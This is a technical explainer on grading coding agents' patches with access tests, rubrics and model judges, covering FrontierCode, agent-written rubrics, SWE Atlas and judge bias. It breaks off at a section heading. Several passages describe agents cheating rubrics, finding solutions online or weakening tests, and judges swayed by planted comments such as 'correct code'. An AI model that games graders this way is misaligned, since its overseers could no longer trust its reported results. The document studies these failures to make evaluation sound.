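The evidence favours combining access tests with an agent that reviews each affected route. The tests give repeatable results for the users someone thought to include, and the reviewer can suggest others. If the reviewer warns that anyone in the owner's company can download an invoice, the grader can create an account for a colleague, make the request and compare the result with the policy. The warning then counts against the patch only if the forbidden request succeeds. Yang and colleagues confirmed each of the 112 flaws they reported in a similar way, using two accounts and a working attack. None of these studies has measured the full combination on agents' patches, so its overall error rate is unknown.

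A scanner is still worth using to look for injection flaws, since it is easy to run and repeatable. The grader should compare its warnings before and after the patch and have a person or another test confirm the new ones. A clean scan shouldn't count as evidence that the permissions are right.

If no policy, reference fix or sibling route shows who should have access, the grader should record the result as undecided. Running more tests won't settle it, because tests can't show who the company wants to have access.

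Some flaws will get past all of these checks. A reviewer can't examine a route that it doesn't know about, and Duarte and colleagues' system failed to list the vulnerable route in 3 of its 30 cases. It still missed all three with a stronger model. Other flaws appear only after a sequence of actions. If the company transfers invoice 2051 to a different customer, the previous owner might keep access through an old download link. All four requests in the table could still return the right results, and the grader would find the flaw only if somebody thought to try the old link after a transfer.

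## How are review rubrics built and run?

A review rubric is a written list of criteria for judging a patch, often with a weight for each. The person building one decides what a good patch must do, chooses how to check each point, and tests the list on good and bad solutions. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose rubrics come from maintainers, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. A language model can write a rubric for about 25 cents after exploring the repository. Model-written rubrics help reviewers choose among candidate patches, but many of the objections they produce are too unreliable to be the sole reason for rejecting a patch.

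### Six ways to check a criterion

FrontierCode belongs to Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Its first version has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers built the tasks from projects they maintain and defined what "mergeable" means for those projects. FrontierCode was partly a response to METR's finding that maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests.

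The agent receives a short task description and the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. The descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, because Lu and colleagues expect the agent to work out the maintainer's intent from the code, as a human contributor would. The grader then checks the patch with some or all of six methods:

| Method | What the grader does | The patch passes if |
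|---|---|---|
| Classical | Adds hidden test files and runs them | Every test passes |
| Command | Runs a shell command, such as the project's build or style check | The command reports no error |
| Reverse-classical | Runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code | The tests fail |
| Adaptive classical | Has a model fit the reference tests or the program to the agent's solution, then runs the tests | The adapted tests pass |
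| Scope | Compares the changes with limits on files, size and meaning | The changes stay within the limits |
| Prompt | Has a model read the patch with a written question in mind | The model's score reaches a threshold |

The reverse-classical method checks whether the agent's tests are useful by running them on the unpatched code, where a test for a bug should fail. A test that always fails would also meet this criterion, so the grader needs to run the tests on the patched code too, which a command can do. The criterion is easy to meet when the task is to add a feature. In the invoice example, any test that expects a PDF will fail on the old code because the address doesn't exist yet, so an agent could meet the criterion without testing a stranger's request.

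Adaptive grading deals with tests that are too narrow. Cognition's tool, mutagent, uses a language model to make small edits that remove mismatches between the tests and a patch. In the pylint task described earlier, it could replace `get_annotation` in the tests with the name the agent chose. The verdict still comes from running code, but it depends on the edit being right. If the model also changes an expected value, a wrong patch can pass. The tool may edit the program instead of the tests, and the grader then tests code the agent didn't submit. Lu and colleagues don't report how often these edits go wrong.

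Scope criteria can set three kinds of limit. File limits specify which files the agent may change, must not change or must delete. Size limits cap the lines changed, the net growth in lines or the number of files. Limits on meaning require a model to check where a change falls or what kind of change it is, for example whether it stays inside one function. A file limit on the package manifest would catch patch B, and a tight cap on growth would catch patch D's 80 copied lines. As with the boundary contracts described earlier, limits that are too narrow would also rule out good designs.

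### What one failed blocker does to a score

Each criterion is either a blocker or a non-blocker. A maintainer would refuse a patch that fails a blocker, which can concern performance or scope as well as correctness. Non-blockers cover qualities such as style and readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it passes, and its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

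Here is an invented rubric for the invoice task, with weights that add up to 10. It assumes that all four agents wrote a test for the new address.

| Criterion | Blocker | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner gets the right PDF | Yes | 3 | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Another customer is refused | Yes | 2 | Met | Met | **Failed** | Met |
| The build and the existing tests succeed | Yes | 1 | Met | Met | Met | Met |
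| The package manifest is unchanged | Yes | 1 | Met | **Failed** | Met | Met |
| The agent's tests fail on the old code | No | 1 | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| The patch reuses existing code | No | 2 | Met | Failed | Met | Failed |
| Weighted sum | | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| **Score** | | | **100%** | **0** | **0** | **80%** |

Patches C and D tie on the weighted sum alone, although C exposes customers' invoices and D only repeats some code. The blocker separates them by giving C a zero. It also gives patch B a zero for a single package, which is right only if this project would refuse the patch for that reason. A later section compares alternatives to the zero.

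FrontierCode reports both the average score and the share of patches that pass, which is useful because agents with the same average score can have different pass rates. An agent that clears the blockers on half its tasks and averages 80% on those scores 40% overall. An agent that clears them on only 40% of its tasks but meets every criterion on those also scores 40%.

### A working patch that the maintainer blocks

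One FrontierCode task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings from many places in its code. The task is to route them all through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which must add the prefix `warning:` and write to standard error (the output channel for errors and warnings) whether or not the user has asked for detailed output.

Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer's rubric requires the whole message to go through the new function:

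```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line only and wrote the rest straight to `std::cerr`, which is C++'s name for standard error:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, because `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes to `std::cerr` too. A test that compares the program's output therefore gives the same result for both. But if a developer later changes the function to send warnings to a log file, the agent's version will put the first line of each message in the file and leave the rest on the screen. The maintainer made this criterion a blocker because the point of the task was to handle warnings in one place.

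A zero still seems harsh for a fault that a reviewer could point out in one comment and an agent could probably fix in a minute. But the objection is sound, and a grader could test for it by temporarily making `LOG_WARNING()` write to a file, triggering a long warning and checking that every line arrives there. This would be a small version of the follow-up task suggested earlier for measuring maintainability.

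### Trying to break the rubric

A rubric can be wrong in more ways than a test suite. Two patches may both work and still deserve different scores, so its builders have to check that better patches score higher as well as that wrong ones fail. Lu and colleagues describe the following process:

1. The task's author writes down the reason for each criterion. The author uses tests for anything that a fixed procedure can decide and a model's judgment for qualities such as readability.
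2. The author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a solution that is wrong or incomplete. Devin also looks for ways to cheat. Any success exposes a false pass.
3. The author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If it fails, the rubric is too rigid.
4. The author writes four solutions meant to score at different points between 0% and 100%, which shows whether the weights separate good work from mediocre work.
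5. An experienced lead reviews the task over several rounds, and then a Cognition researcher reviews it with the lead and the author. For a random subset, researchers also solve the task themselves to see whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

Reviewers can send a task back at any stage, and most tasks go through several revisions.

The third step, which looks for false fails, is the most valuable for graders elsewhere. Its weakness is that the rubric's author also writes the alternative solution, and may write one similar to the design they already have in mind, missing a good solution built on another idea. Asking a second maintainer to solve the task without seeing the rubric would be a stronger check. It would also show whether two maintainers agree on the blockers, which Lu and colleagues don't report.

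### Scores from three versions

Version 1.0 appeared in June 2026 with three nested sets of tasks. Extended contains all 150 tasks, Main the hardest 100, and Diamond the hardest 50. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every effort setting and reported the setting with the best average.

| Model | Diamond | Main | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 34.3% | 51.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.8% | 16% | 37% |

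GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. The widely noticed 13.4% covers only the hardest third of the benchmark. Because the sets are nested, their scores imply that Opus 4.8 averaged about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50, assuming the same effort setting was best for all three sets. If Cognition ranked the tasks by how badly models did on them, which isn't stated in the announcement, the low Diamond scores are partly a result of that selection.

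According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a rule added in version 1.1 lets agents use the internet for legitimate purposes, but a run scores zero if Cognition flags it for consulting a source that contains the solution. Such a rule is needed because, as the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns, an agent with unrestricted shell access can find the corrected code online. Version 1.1 reports only Main and Extended.

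Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, introduced harder tasks, including security patches and performance work. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. The tasks come from 55% more repositories and have 43% more blockers. Cognition ran the same eight models on both versions:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
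|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from about 11 points to 28. The models are the same in both columns, so every drop comes from the benchmark. More blockers would lower scores even if the patches were equally good. If an agent clears each blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others, it clears all of them on 70% of tasks with seven blockers but on only 60% of tasks with ten (43% more blockers).

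Some of the new blockers concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, which covers conditions that the prompt leaves out but the agent could infer. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. This can conflict with the scope criteria, which penalise unrequested changes. The same extra edit could earn credit under one rubric and a zero under another, so the task's author has to decide in advance which parallel bugs belong to the task.

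The safest comparison is between models within one column. The rise from 13.4% in June to 45.5% in October doesn't measure progress, because the tasks, the blockers and the rules all changed. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 are also hard to compare, because Cognition doesn't specify in its comparison whether Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on Main or Extended. Opus 4.8 had scored 34.3% on one and 51.8% on the other, so the improvement could be large or small.

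Even within a column, each score measures a model together with the software that runs it. Epoch AI lists Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin among the agent software used for version 1.1. The choice of software can change scores a lot. In the Center for AI Safety's own runs on SWE-Bench Pro, GPT models always did better in Codex than in a plain command-line setup, by 4% to 25%.

### Reasons for caution

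Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers in training, which is a good reason given what happened to SWE-bench Verified. But outsiders also can't read the rubrics and dispute a blocker, as OpenAI's engineers could with the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI's entry for version 1.1 is labeled "Not enough info".

Cognition also has a stake in the ranking because it trains its own coding models, including SWE-1.6 and evidently its successor, the SWE-2 in the table. It also has commercial ties to other companies whose models it ranks. In Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* (2026), one of FrontierCode's developers praises Claude Fable 5 as the first model he would leave running overnight in Devin. There is no sign that these interests shaped the scores, and SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth when Cognition made the benchmark harder. Independent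 runs would still be stronger evidence that the ranking is unbiased.

The claim that most needs checking is that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer mistakes than rival benchmarks. The announcement first gives the 81% as a reduction in false passes compared with SWE-Bench Pro, but later as a reduction in all misclassifications, including false fails, compared with "other leading benchmarks".

These are very different claims. Suppose a rival benchmark wrongly passes 10 patches in 100 and wrongly fails another 10. If FrontierCode cut only the false passes by 81%, it would still misjudge about 12 patches in 100. If it cut both kinds of error by that much, it would misjudge about 4. The first result is also easier to achieve, since a grader can reduce false passes by being stricter. The baseline is also weak, since OpenAI has judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks to be broken.

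Lu and colleagues say the figure comes from analysing agents' runs, but they don't say who decided which verdicts were mistakes. If people at Cognition judged the patches by the standards they had built into the rubrics, FrontierCode would look more accurate than it is. Spending 40 hours of work on each task very plausibly produces better grading than automatic collection, but the 81% is too loosely defined to show how much better.

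Human patches don't always meet the standard either. In version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in version 1.0. Cognition says its reviews often found subtle edge cases in the merged code, and in one project an auditing agent found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. A low score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that an agent is worse than the people who contribute to these projects.

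### Rubrics written by an agent

At 40 hours a task, FrontierCode's 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours of skilled work. Nobody could do that for the many thousands of tasks used in training. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had a model write the rubrics instead:

1. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets the issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix. It can search and read the code for up to 30 turns, but it can't see the hidden tests, the reference fix or the project's history.
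2. It writes a rubric file with criteria under four headings. File Change asks whether the edits are small and in the right place, and Spec Alignment whether they do what the issue asks. Integrity covers cheating and needless upheaval, such as weakened tests or changed dependencies. Runtime asks whether the code looks likely to run as intended.
3. It gives each criterion a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have).
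4. A second model, GPT-5, reads a patch and marks each criterion as met or not, without running any code.

If *w* is a criterion's weight and *s* is 1 when the patch meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the patch's score is

*S* = Σ*ws* / Σ*w*.

A model produced 16 patches for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Raghavendra and colleagues selected the patch with the highest rubric score for each task. The table shows how often the selected patch passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

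| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other 15 | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a fix written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| A model's direct rating of each patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| **Rubric written by an agent** | **40.6%** | **54.2%** |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

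The rubrics closed 56% to 63% of the gap between a random choice and a perfect one. But their lead over a model's direct rating is only 3.5 to 4 points, and the 54.2% figure alone has a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way. The lead is more credible because it appears with both sets of patches.

Much of the benefit comes from exploring the repository. When Sonnet 4.5 wrote rubrics from the issue alone, the success rate fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B's patches and by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder's. For Qwen3-32B, this was slightly worse than direct rating. Without the repository, the model wrote vague criteria, such as one requiring changes to the code that handles relational operators, whereas with it the model named the class and the method to add. Precise criteria are easier to mark, but they can fail a good patch that solves the problem somewhere else.

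The choice of rubric writer mattered more than the choice of marker. Rubrics by the strongest models led to success rates of about 54% on Qwen3-Coder's patches, while those by Qwen3-32B led to about 43%. Replacing GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the marker lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points.

Writing the rubric cost $0.245 per task and grading each patch cost $0.003, so choosing among 16 patches cost $0.293. Doing the same with agent-written tests cost $0.515.

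These success rates count a choice as right whenever the patch passes the hidden tests, so a rubric gets no credit for steering the choice away from a patch that passes but is badly made. Some passing patches deserve the low scores a rubric gives them. In one Matplotlib task, saving a figure crashed because the library called a positioning function without a renderer, the object that draws the figure. Qwen3-32B's patch returned a dummy box of zero size when the renderer was missing. This stopped the crash and passed every test but did not fix the cause, and the rubric gave the patch a low score.

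Raghavendra and colleagues looked more widely at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. They had GPT-5 use the issue, the tests and the reference fix to classify the criteria these patches failed. It classified 54% as useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. It classified the other 46% as being of little use, for instance because they repeated another criterion or required one particular fix. GPT-5 had also scored the patches, so it was partly reviewing its own work. Human developers' real fixes also lost marks, averaging 0.82 on Sonnet 4.5's rubrics, often because a criterion was too specific about where to make the edit.

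A selector can tolerate a criterion like that if it lowers every candidate's score by the same amount, but in a grader that treats every criterion as a blocker, a single bad one would reject every good patch. That may be why weights without blockers suit machine-written rubrics. Without blockers, though, a patch can miss an essential requirement and still score well. Suppose an agent writes 20 criteria for the invoice task with a total weight of 40, and one of them, with a weight of 3, requires the ownership check. Patch C meets all the others and scores 37/40, or 92.5%. If patch A is among the candidates, the selector picks it because it scores higher. If every candidate lacks the check, the selector returns patch C with its high score.

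## How reliable are model judges of code?

A model judge usually gives the same verdict when it grades the same code on the same criterion twice, and it usually agrees with human experts on narrow criteria. It does much worse at finding faults that nobody has described to it. A comment in the code or a label attached to it can also change the verdict, even though the code works the same way.

A model judge can repeat its verdict and agree with other judges, yet still disagree with experts. Suppose a judge wrongly reports on every run that patch C checks who owns the invoice. Its verdict is perfectly repeatable, and if other models make the same mistake, the judges also agree with one another. Only a comparison with someone who knows the right answer would reveal the error.

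### Allowing for lucky agreement

Raw agreement can make a poor judge look good. Suppose an expert and a model each grade 100 patches on one criterion, and each marks 90 of them as meeting it:

| | Model: met | Model: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: met | 82 | 8 |
| Expert: not met | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 patches. But two graders who each marked 90% of patches as "met" at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

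κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.11, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This low value fairly reflects the model's performance, because the model caught only two of the ten patches that the expert failed. If each grader had marked 50 patches as "met" and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 50% and κ would be 0.68.

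### Three tests in one benchmark

Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) made all three comparisons in *SWE Atlas*. Raghavendra also led the study of agent-written rubrics in the previous section. SWE Atlas is a Scale AI benchmark with 284 tasks from 18 open-source projects. In 124 tasks the agent answers a question about a codebase, in 90 it writes tests, and in 70 it restructures code without changing what the code does. Software engineers wrote yes-or-no criteria for each task, averaging between 10 and 18 depending on the task type. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, marks each criterion separately.

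The judge has a large effect on the scores. On the restructuring tasks, models pass the tests 60% to 80% of the time, but they meet all the required criteria about 15 to 40 percentage points less often.

| Comparison | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A judge with itself | Ran Opus 4.5 five times on 30 responses | Unanimous on 99.2% of criteria, κ 0.98 |
| Judges with one another | Compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 1,306 judgments | κ from 0.74 to 0.84 |
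| Judges with people | Compared three models with human graders on 200 gradings | κ 0.88 for Opus 4.5, 0.84 for GPT-5, 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro |

All 30 responses in the first test were answers to questions about code, so the 99.2% is not direct evidence about patches. The human comparison covered all three types of task, but the responses came from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so each of those models was partly grading its own work.

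A κ of 0.88 is high for a single criterion, but errors accumulate when a task has many criteria. If half the criteria are met, this κ corresponds to about 94% agreement. If a task has ten required criteria and the judge independently rejects each met criterion 6% of the time, a response that meets all ten would pass about 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰).

The benchmark's instructions to the judge could cause a repeatable error. One example criterion for restructuring tasks reads "Does NOT introduce a new dependency on `unsafe` Rust code". The judge is supposed to answer "YES" if the patch does introduce such code, because a later step reverses the answer for criteria about unwanted behaviour. A judge that took the criterion literally would give the opposite answer, and could do so on all five runs. The paper doesn't report whether this happened.

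### Rubric scores against test results

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, tested a judge on patches, using test results as the standard. They adapted the agent-written rubrics described in the previous section. They told the agent, which ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write only criteria that any correct patch could meet. They also suggested how many criteria to write, using the formula 8 + *L*/12, rounded and capped at 60, where *L* is the number of lines the reference fix changed. They gave the agent no other information about that fix. GPT-5.4 then marked each patch without running the code or seeing the repository or the weights.

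Gerek and colleagues scored 7,291 patches from 15 systems on SWE-bench Verified. The average score was 0.84 for patches that passed the tests and 0.51 for those that failed.

On the 400 tasks with both passing and failing patches, a random passing patch outscored a random failing one 82.6% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 83.8% on tasks that the researchers hadn't used to tune the instructions. It was 87.2% for passing patches that resembled the reference fix but 76.3% for those written differently, so some criteria may still favour one particular solution, or the models may have remembered the public fixes.

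The scores are better for comparing systems than for judging a single patch. Ranking the 15 systems by the average score of their failing patches gave almost the same order as ranking them by how many tasks they resolved. But 17.9% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing one. One of them scored 0.94 despite an indentation error that stopped the program from loading, which a syntax checker would have caught.

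Some disagreements came from flaws in the tests. In one Django task, a year outside the permitted range caused a crash, and the tests required the exact result `0-0-0`, which wasn't in the issue. Nine patches handled the error in another reasonable way, so they failed the tests despite scoring 1.0 on the rubric.

Gerek and colleagues also repeated the grading five times for 400 patches. The verdict changed at least once for 4.8% of the criteria, compared with 0.8% in SWE Atlas. A patch's score typically varied by 0.02 between runs with the same rubric, and by about four times as much across three separately written rubrics. A small lead on one machine-written rubric is therefore weak evidence that one patch is better than another.

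All five researchers work for Faros AI, a vendor, and they recommend the method for choosing between coding agents. They published the rubrics and verdicts, so others can check the results.

### The reference fix as a control

A rubric that gives a low score to a fix the project accepted needs checking before use. Gerek and colleagues scored all 500 reference fixes with rubrics. The average score was 0.81, and 47 fixes scored below 0.5. Only 59 met every criterion, so requiring fixes to meet them all would have rejected 88%.

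A low score has three possible explanations: the rubric requires something the task doesn't, the fix has a real weakness, or the judge misread the fix. Someone has to look at the failed criterion to find out which. The reference fixes lost most marks on criteria about which files and functions to change, which we would expect if some rubrics were too specific about where to make the edit.

The judge can also be inconsistent. In another Django task, four patches consisted only of the same one-line change to a default file permission, but three scored 0.76 and the fourth 0.24. Identical changes should get identical scores, so submitting equivalent patches to the judge is another easy control.

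A high score for the reference fix is weaker evidence about a rubric than a low score. Under a rubric that left out the invoice ownership check, the reference fix could still score 100%, and patch C would score the same. Scoring the reference fix also can't show whether a rubric is fair to a different solution, so FrontierCode's rubric authors try alternative solutions too.

### Finding a fault that nobody has named

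A judge given the question "Does the patch refuse a request from another customer?" has been told what to look for, but a reviewer who receives only the patch has to think of that question first. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) measured how often models raise the problems that human reviewers raised. The benchmark has 350 merged pull requests from 65 projects, and Kumar tested eight models on 100 of them.

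Each model listed the problems it found, and a judge, GPT-5.2, compared the model's comments with the human reviewers'. Given the changes and a short summary, the models identified 21% to 31% of the issues the reviewers had raised. (The paper's abstract gives the lower limit as 15%, but its results table doesn't support that.) The judge also classed 19% to 42% of the models' comments as fabricated, meaning factually wrong or about code the model hadn't been shown.

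Human reviewers miss issues too, so the judge labelled sound comments that no human had made "plausible". Kumar had no second group of human reviewers to compare with the models, and such a group might also have found well under 100% of the first group's issues. Several of the models, including GPT-4o, were old by 2026, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 found only 30% of the issues.

The result also depends on the judge that matched the comments. Kumar took ten of its verdicts for each of the three labels, regraded them without seeing the judge's answers, and agreed on 25 of the 30. Chance agreement is one third, so κ is (0.833 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333) = 0.75. With only 30 verdicts, the true κ could plausibly range from about 0.5 to 0.9. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with GPT-5.2 on 78.7% of 127 comments (κ 0.62).

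The human agreement figures in SWE Atlas measure how well a judge answers questions that experts have already written, so they don't apply to open-ended review.

### Do models favour their own work?

Models already review a lot of code written by models. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents between January 2024 and April 2026. At least 248,641 of them (8.8%) received a review from an AI product. In most of those cases, the same product had written the code.

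Three of the four products that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could compare left more comments on their own pull requests than on those of other products. Copilot, for example, averaged 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on the others. The fourth product, OpenAI Codex, showed almost no difference. If products were lenient toward their own code, they might be expected to leave fewer comments on it. The higher averages came mainly from a small number of pull requests with many comments.

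These counts don't settle whether products favour their own work. The pull requests differed in size, language and project, and nobody checked whether the comments were right. Two products may also run the same underlying model.

A better test compares the judge's verdicts with an independent standard, because a model that scores its own code highly may simply have written better code. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes this argument for model judges in general. For code, test results can serve as the standard. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) subtracts the share of programs that pass their tests from the share the judge marks correct. Suppose a judge approves 70% of its own patches, though only 60% pass, and 55% of another model's patches, though only 50% pass. It overrates its own work by 10 points and the other model's by 5, and the 5-point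 difference suggests favouritism. Faults in the tests could also distort this comparison.

A label alone can make a model judge favour work presented as its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated sets of constraints for stories. They showed no preference for their own sets when they weren't told who had chosen them. Scores rose when a label attributed a set to the judge and fell when it attributed the set to another model, whether or not the label was true. The study didn't use code, and it removed differences in writing style. A judge might still recognise its own style in a patch, so hiding the author's name may not remove all of the bias.

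### Comments, confident notes and length

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether model judges respond to details that don't affect how a program works. For each of 200 programming problems, they took one correct and one incorrect solution in each of five languages, 2,000 programs in all, and asked models which were correct. They then changed the programs' comments, variable names or unused code and asked again.

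| Change to the program | Judge | Programs | Judged correctly before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the comment "correct code" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Incorrect, Python | 80.7% | 65.3% |
| Replaces variable names with random letters | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Incorrect, Python | 63.5% | 51.8% |
| Adds comments that describe a different task | GPT-4o | Correct, Java | 86.5% | 59.8% |

Asking the judges to write test cases before deciding didn't remove the effect. These models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

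A later study, *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), kept the code the same and changed what the prompt said about it. The judge had to choose the better of two candidates, and the prompt could include a note saying that one was a refined version, came from a well-known model or matched an expert handbook. Such notes often raised accuracy when they favoured the better candidate and lowered it when they favoured the worse one. The largest change for a GPT-based judge came in choosing between sets of tests, where a note about attractive formatting and trivia lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%.

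The length of an explanation can also matter. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges with choices developers had made while working. When the developers were asking a chatbot for help with code, the judges preferred longer explanations, while the developers preferred shorter ones.

None of these experiments used a detailed rubric to grade patches to whole projects, so the size of the effect in that setting is unknown. The risk is greatest in training, where a model rewarded according to the judge's verdict can learn to write confident comments if they improve that verdict. A grader can check for this effect by removing the comments from a sample of patches, judging them again and reviewing any verdict that changes, except on criteria about the comments themselves.

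### Making the verdicts more dependable

The usual advice is to give the judge one fact per criterion. "The handler calls the existing PDF helper" fits this advice, but "the handler is secure and well structured" combines several judgments. Raghavendra and colleagues credit single-fact criteria for the agreement in SWE Atlas, but they didn't test the same judges on broader ones. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) offers indirect support. It compared judges with three human annotators on 200 cases of agents' behaviour. The judges agreed strongly with people on narrow checks, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracing every action through a long log. The security reviewers described earlier also found far more flaws when they examined one route at a time.

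The evidence on giving a judge access to the repository is mixed. Rubric writers did better with it, and so did security reviewers that could search the code. But in SWE-PRBench, all eight models scored lower when the prompt included extra material from the project. Sonnet 4.6's overall score fell from 0.19 to 0.12. Kumar fixed this material in advance, at no more than 2,500 tokens (short pieces of text), and the models couldn't search for anything else. A judge should probably be able to look up a particular function when a criterion depends on it, but adding surrounding code to every prompt may do harm. Gerek and colleagues didn't test whether their judge would do better with repository access.

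Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. If they all misread the same patches, the vote is still right only 90% of the time. Neither SWE Atlas nor SWE-PRBench compares a majority vote with expert verdicts, so the benefit for patches is uncertain. Disagreements between judges can still help people choose which verdicts to check.

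The grader should also keep the judge's version and settings fixed while comparing agents. When Gerek and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to medium, 107 of their 400 patches changed by more than 0.10 in average score. The verdicts became slightly less repeatable, and the study can't show which setting was more accurate.

Of these safeguards, only human spot checks measure whether the verdicts are right. The person should grade without seeing the judge's answer, as Kumar did, and should check plenty of rejections as well as passes. The sample also has to be large enough, since with five errors in 100 randomly chosen verdicts, the true error rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. On matters of taste, two people should grade the same patches, because people disagree too. In Mittal and colleagues' study, a majority of annotators agreed with the original developer's choice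 in only 67% to 83% of 30 examples, depending on the type of task.

Checking verdicts won't reveal a criterion that the rubric left out. To find missing criteria, Gerek and colleagues recommend asking experts to list a task's requirements without seeing the rubric. In the invoice example, an expert might note that administrators need access to every invoice, a requirement missing from the rubric.

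## How should the checks be combined into one verdict?

A grader should reject a patch for a few serious faults and let everything else raise or lower its score. In almost any project, letting strangers read invoices is serious enough to reject a patch, while copying 80 lines of code should usually just lower the score. Any check that can reject a patch will reject some good ones by mistake, so each of these checks has to be accurate. Checks need even more care when they supply the reward in training, because a model can learn to satisfy a check without fixing the problem behind it.

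### Three rules applied to four patches

The table scores the invoice patches on seven invented criteria. The weights run from 1 to 3, as in the rubrics of Raghavendra and colleagues, and the first three criteria are blockers.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner gets the right PDF | 3 | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Another customer is refused | 3 | Met | Met | **Failed** | Met |
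| The existing tests pass | 3 | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| The patch adds no needless package | 2 | Met | Failed | Met | Met |
| It reuses the project's code | 2 | Met | Failed | Met | Failed |
| It repeats no long block of code | 1 | Met | Met | Met | Failed |
| It is no longer than necessary | 1 | Met | Met | Met | Failed |
| **Rule 1: every check must pass** | | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
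| **Rule 2: weighted sum** | | 100% | 73% | 80% | 73% |
| **Rule 3: blockers, then weighted sum** | | 100% | 73% | 0 | 73% |

The weighted sum ranks patch C, which exposes customers' invoices, above patch D, which only repeats some code. Patch C fails only the permission check, which has the highest possible weight of three points, while patch D fails three criteria worth a total of four points because of its copied block. Raising the permission check's weight to five would put patch C behind patch D, at 71% against 76%, but adding a few more criteria about tidiness could reverse the order again.

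Requiring every check to pass rejects patch C without any need for weights. But it gives patch D the same verdict as patch C. With a long rubric, it would also reject most human work, as it would have done with Gerek and colleagues' reference fixes.

The third rule, which FrontierCode uses, rejects patch C and still gives patches B and D credit for working safely. Its result depends on which criteria the project treats as blockers. The earlier FrontierCode-style rubric made the needless package a blocker, but this example doesn't. If someone needs a yes or no, the grader can accept every patch that meets all the blocking criteria and report the quality score separately.

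When some checks stay undecided, the grader can report the score as a range. If 40% of an agent's patches pass every blocking check and another 10% are undecided, the agent's score lies between 40% and 50%.

### What strictness costs

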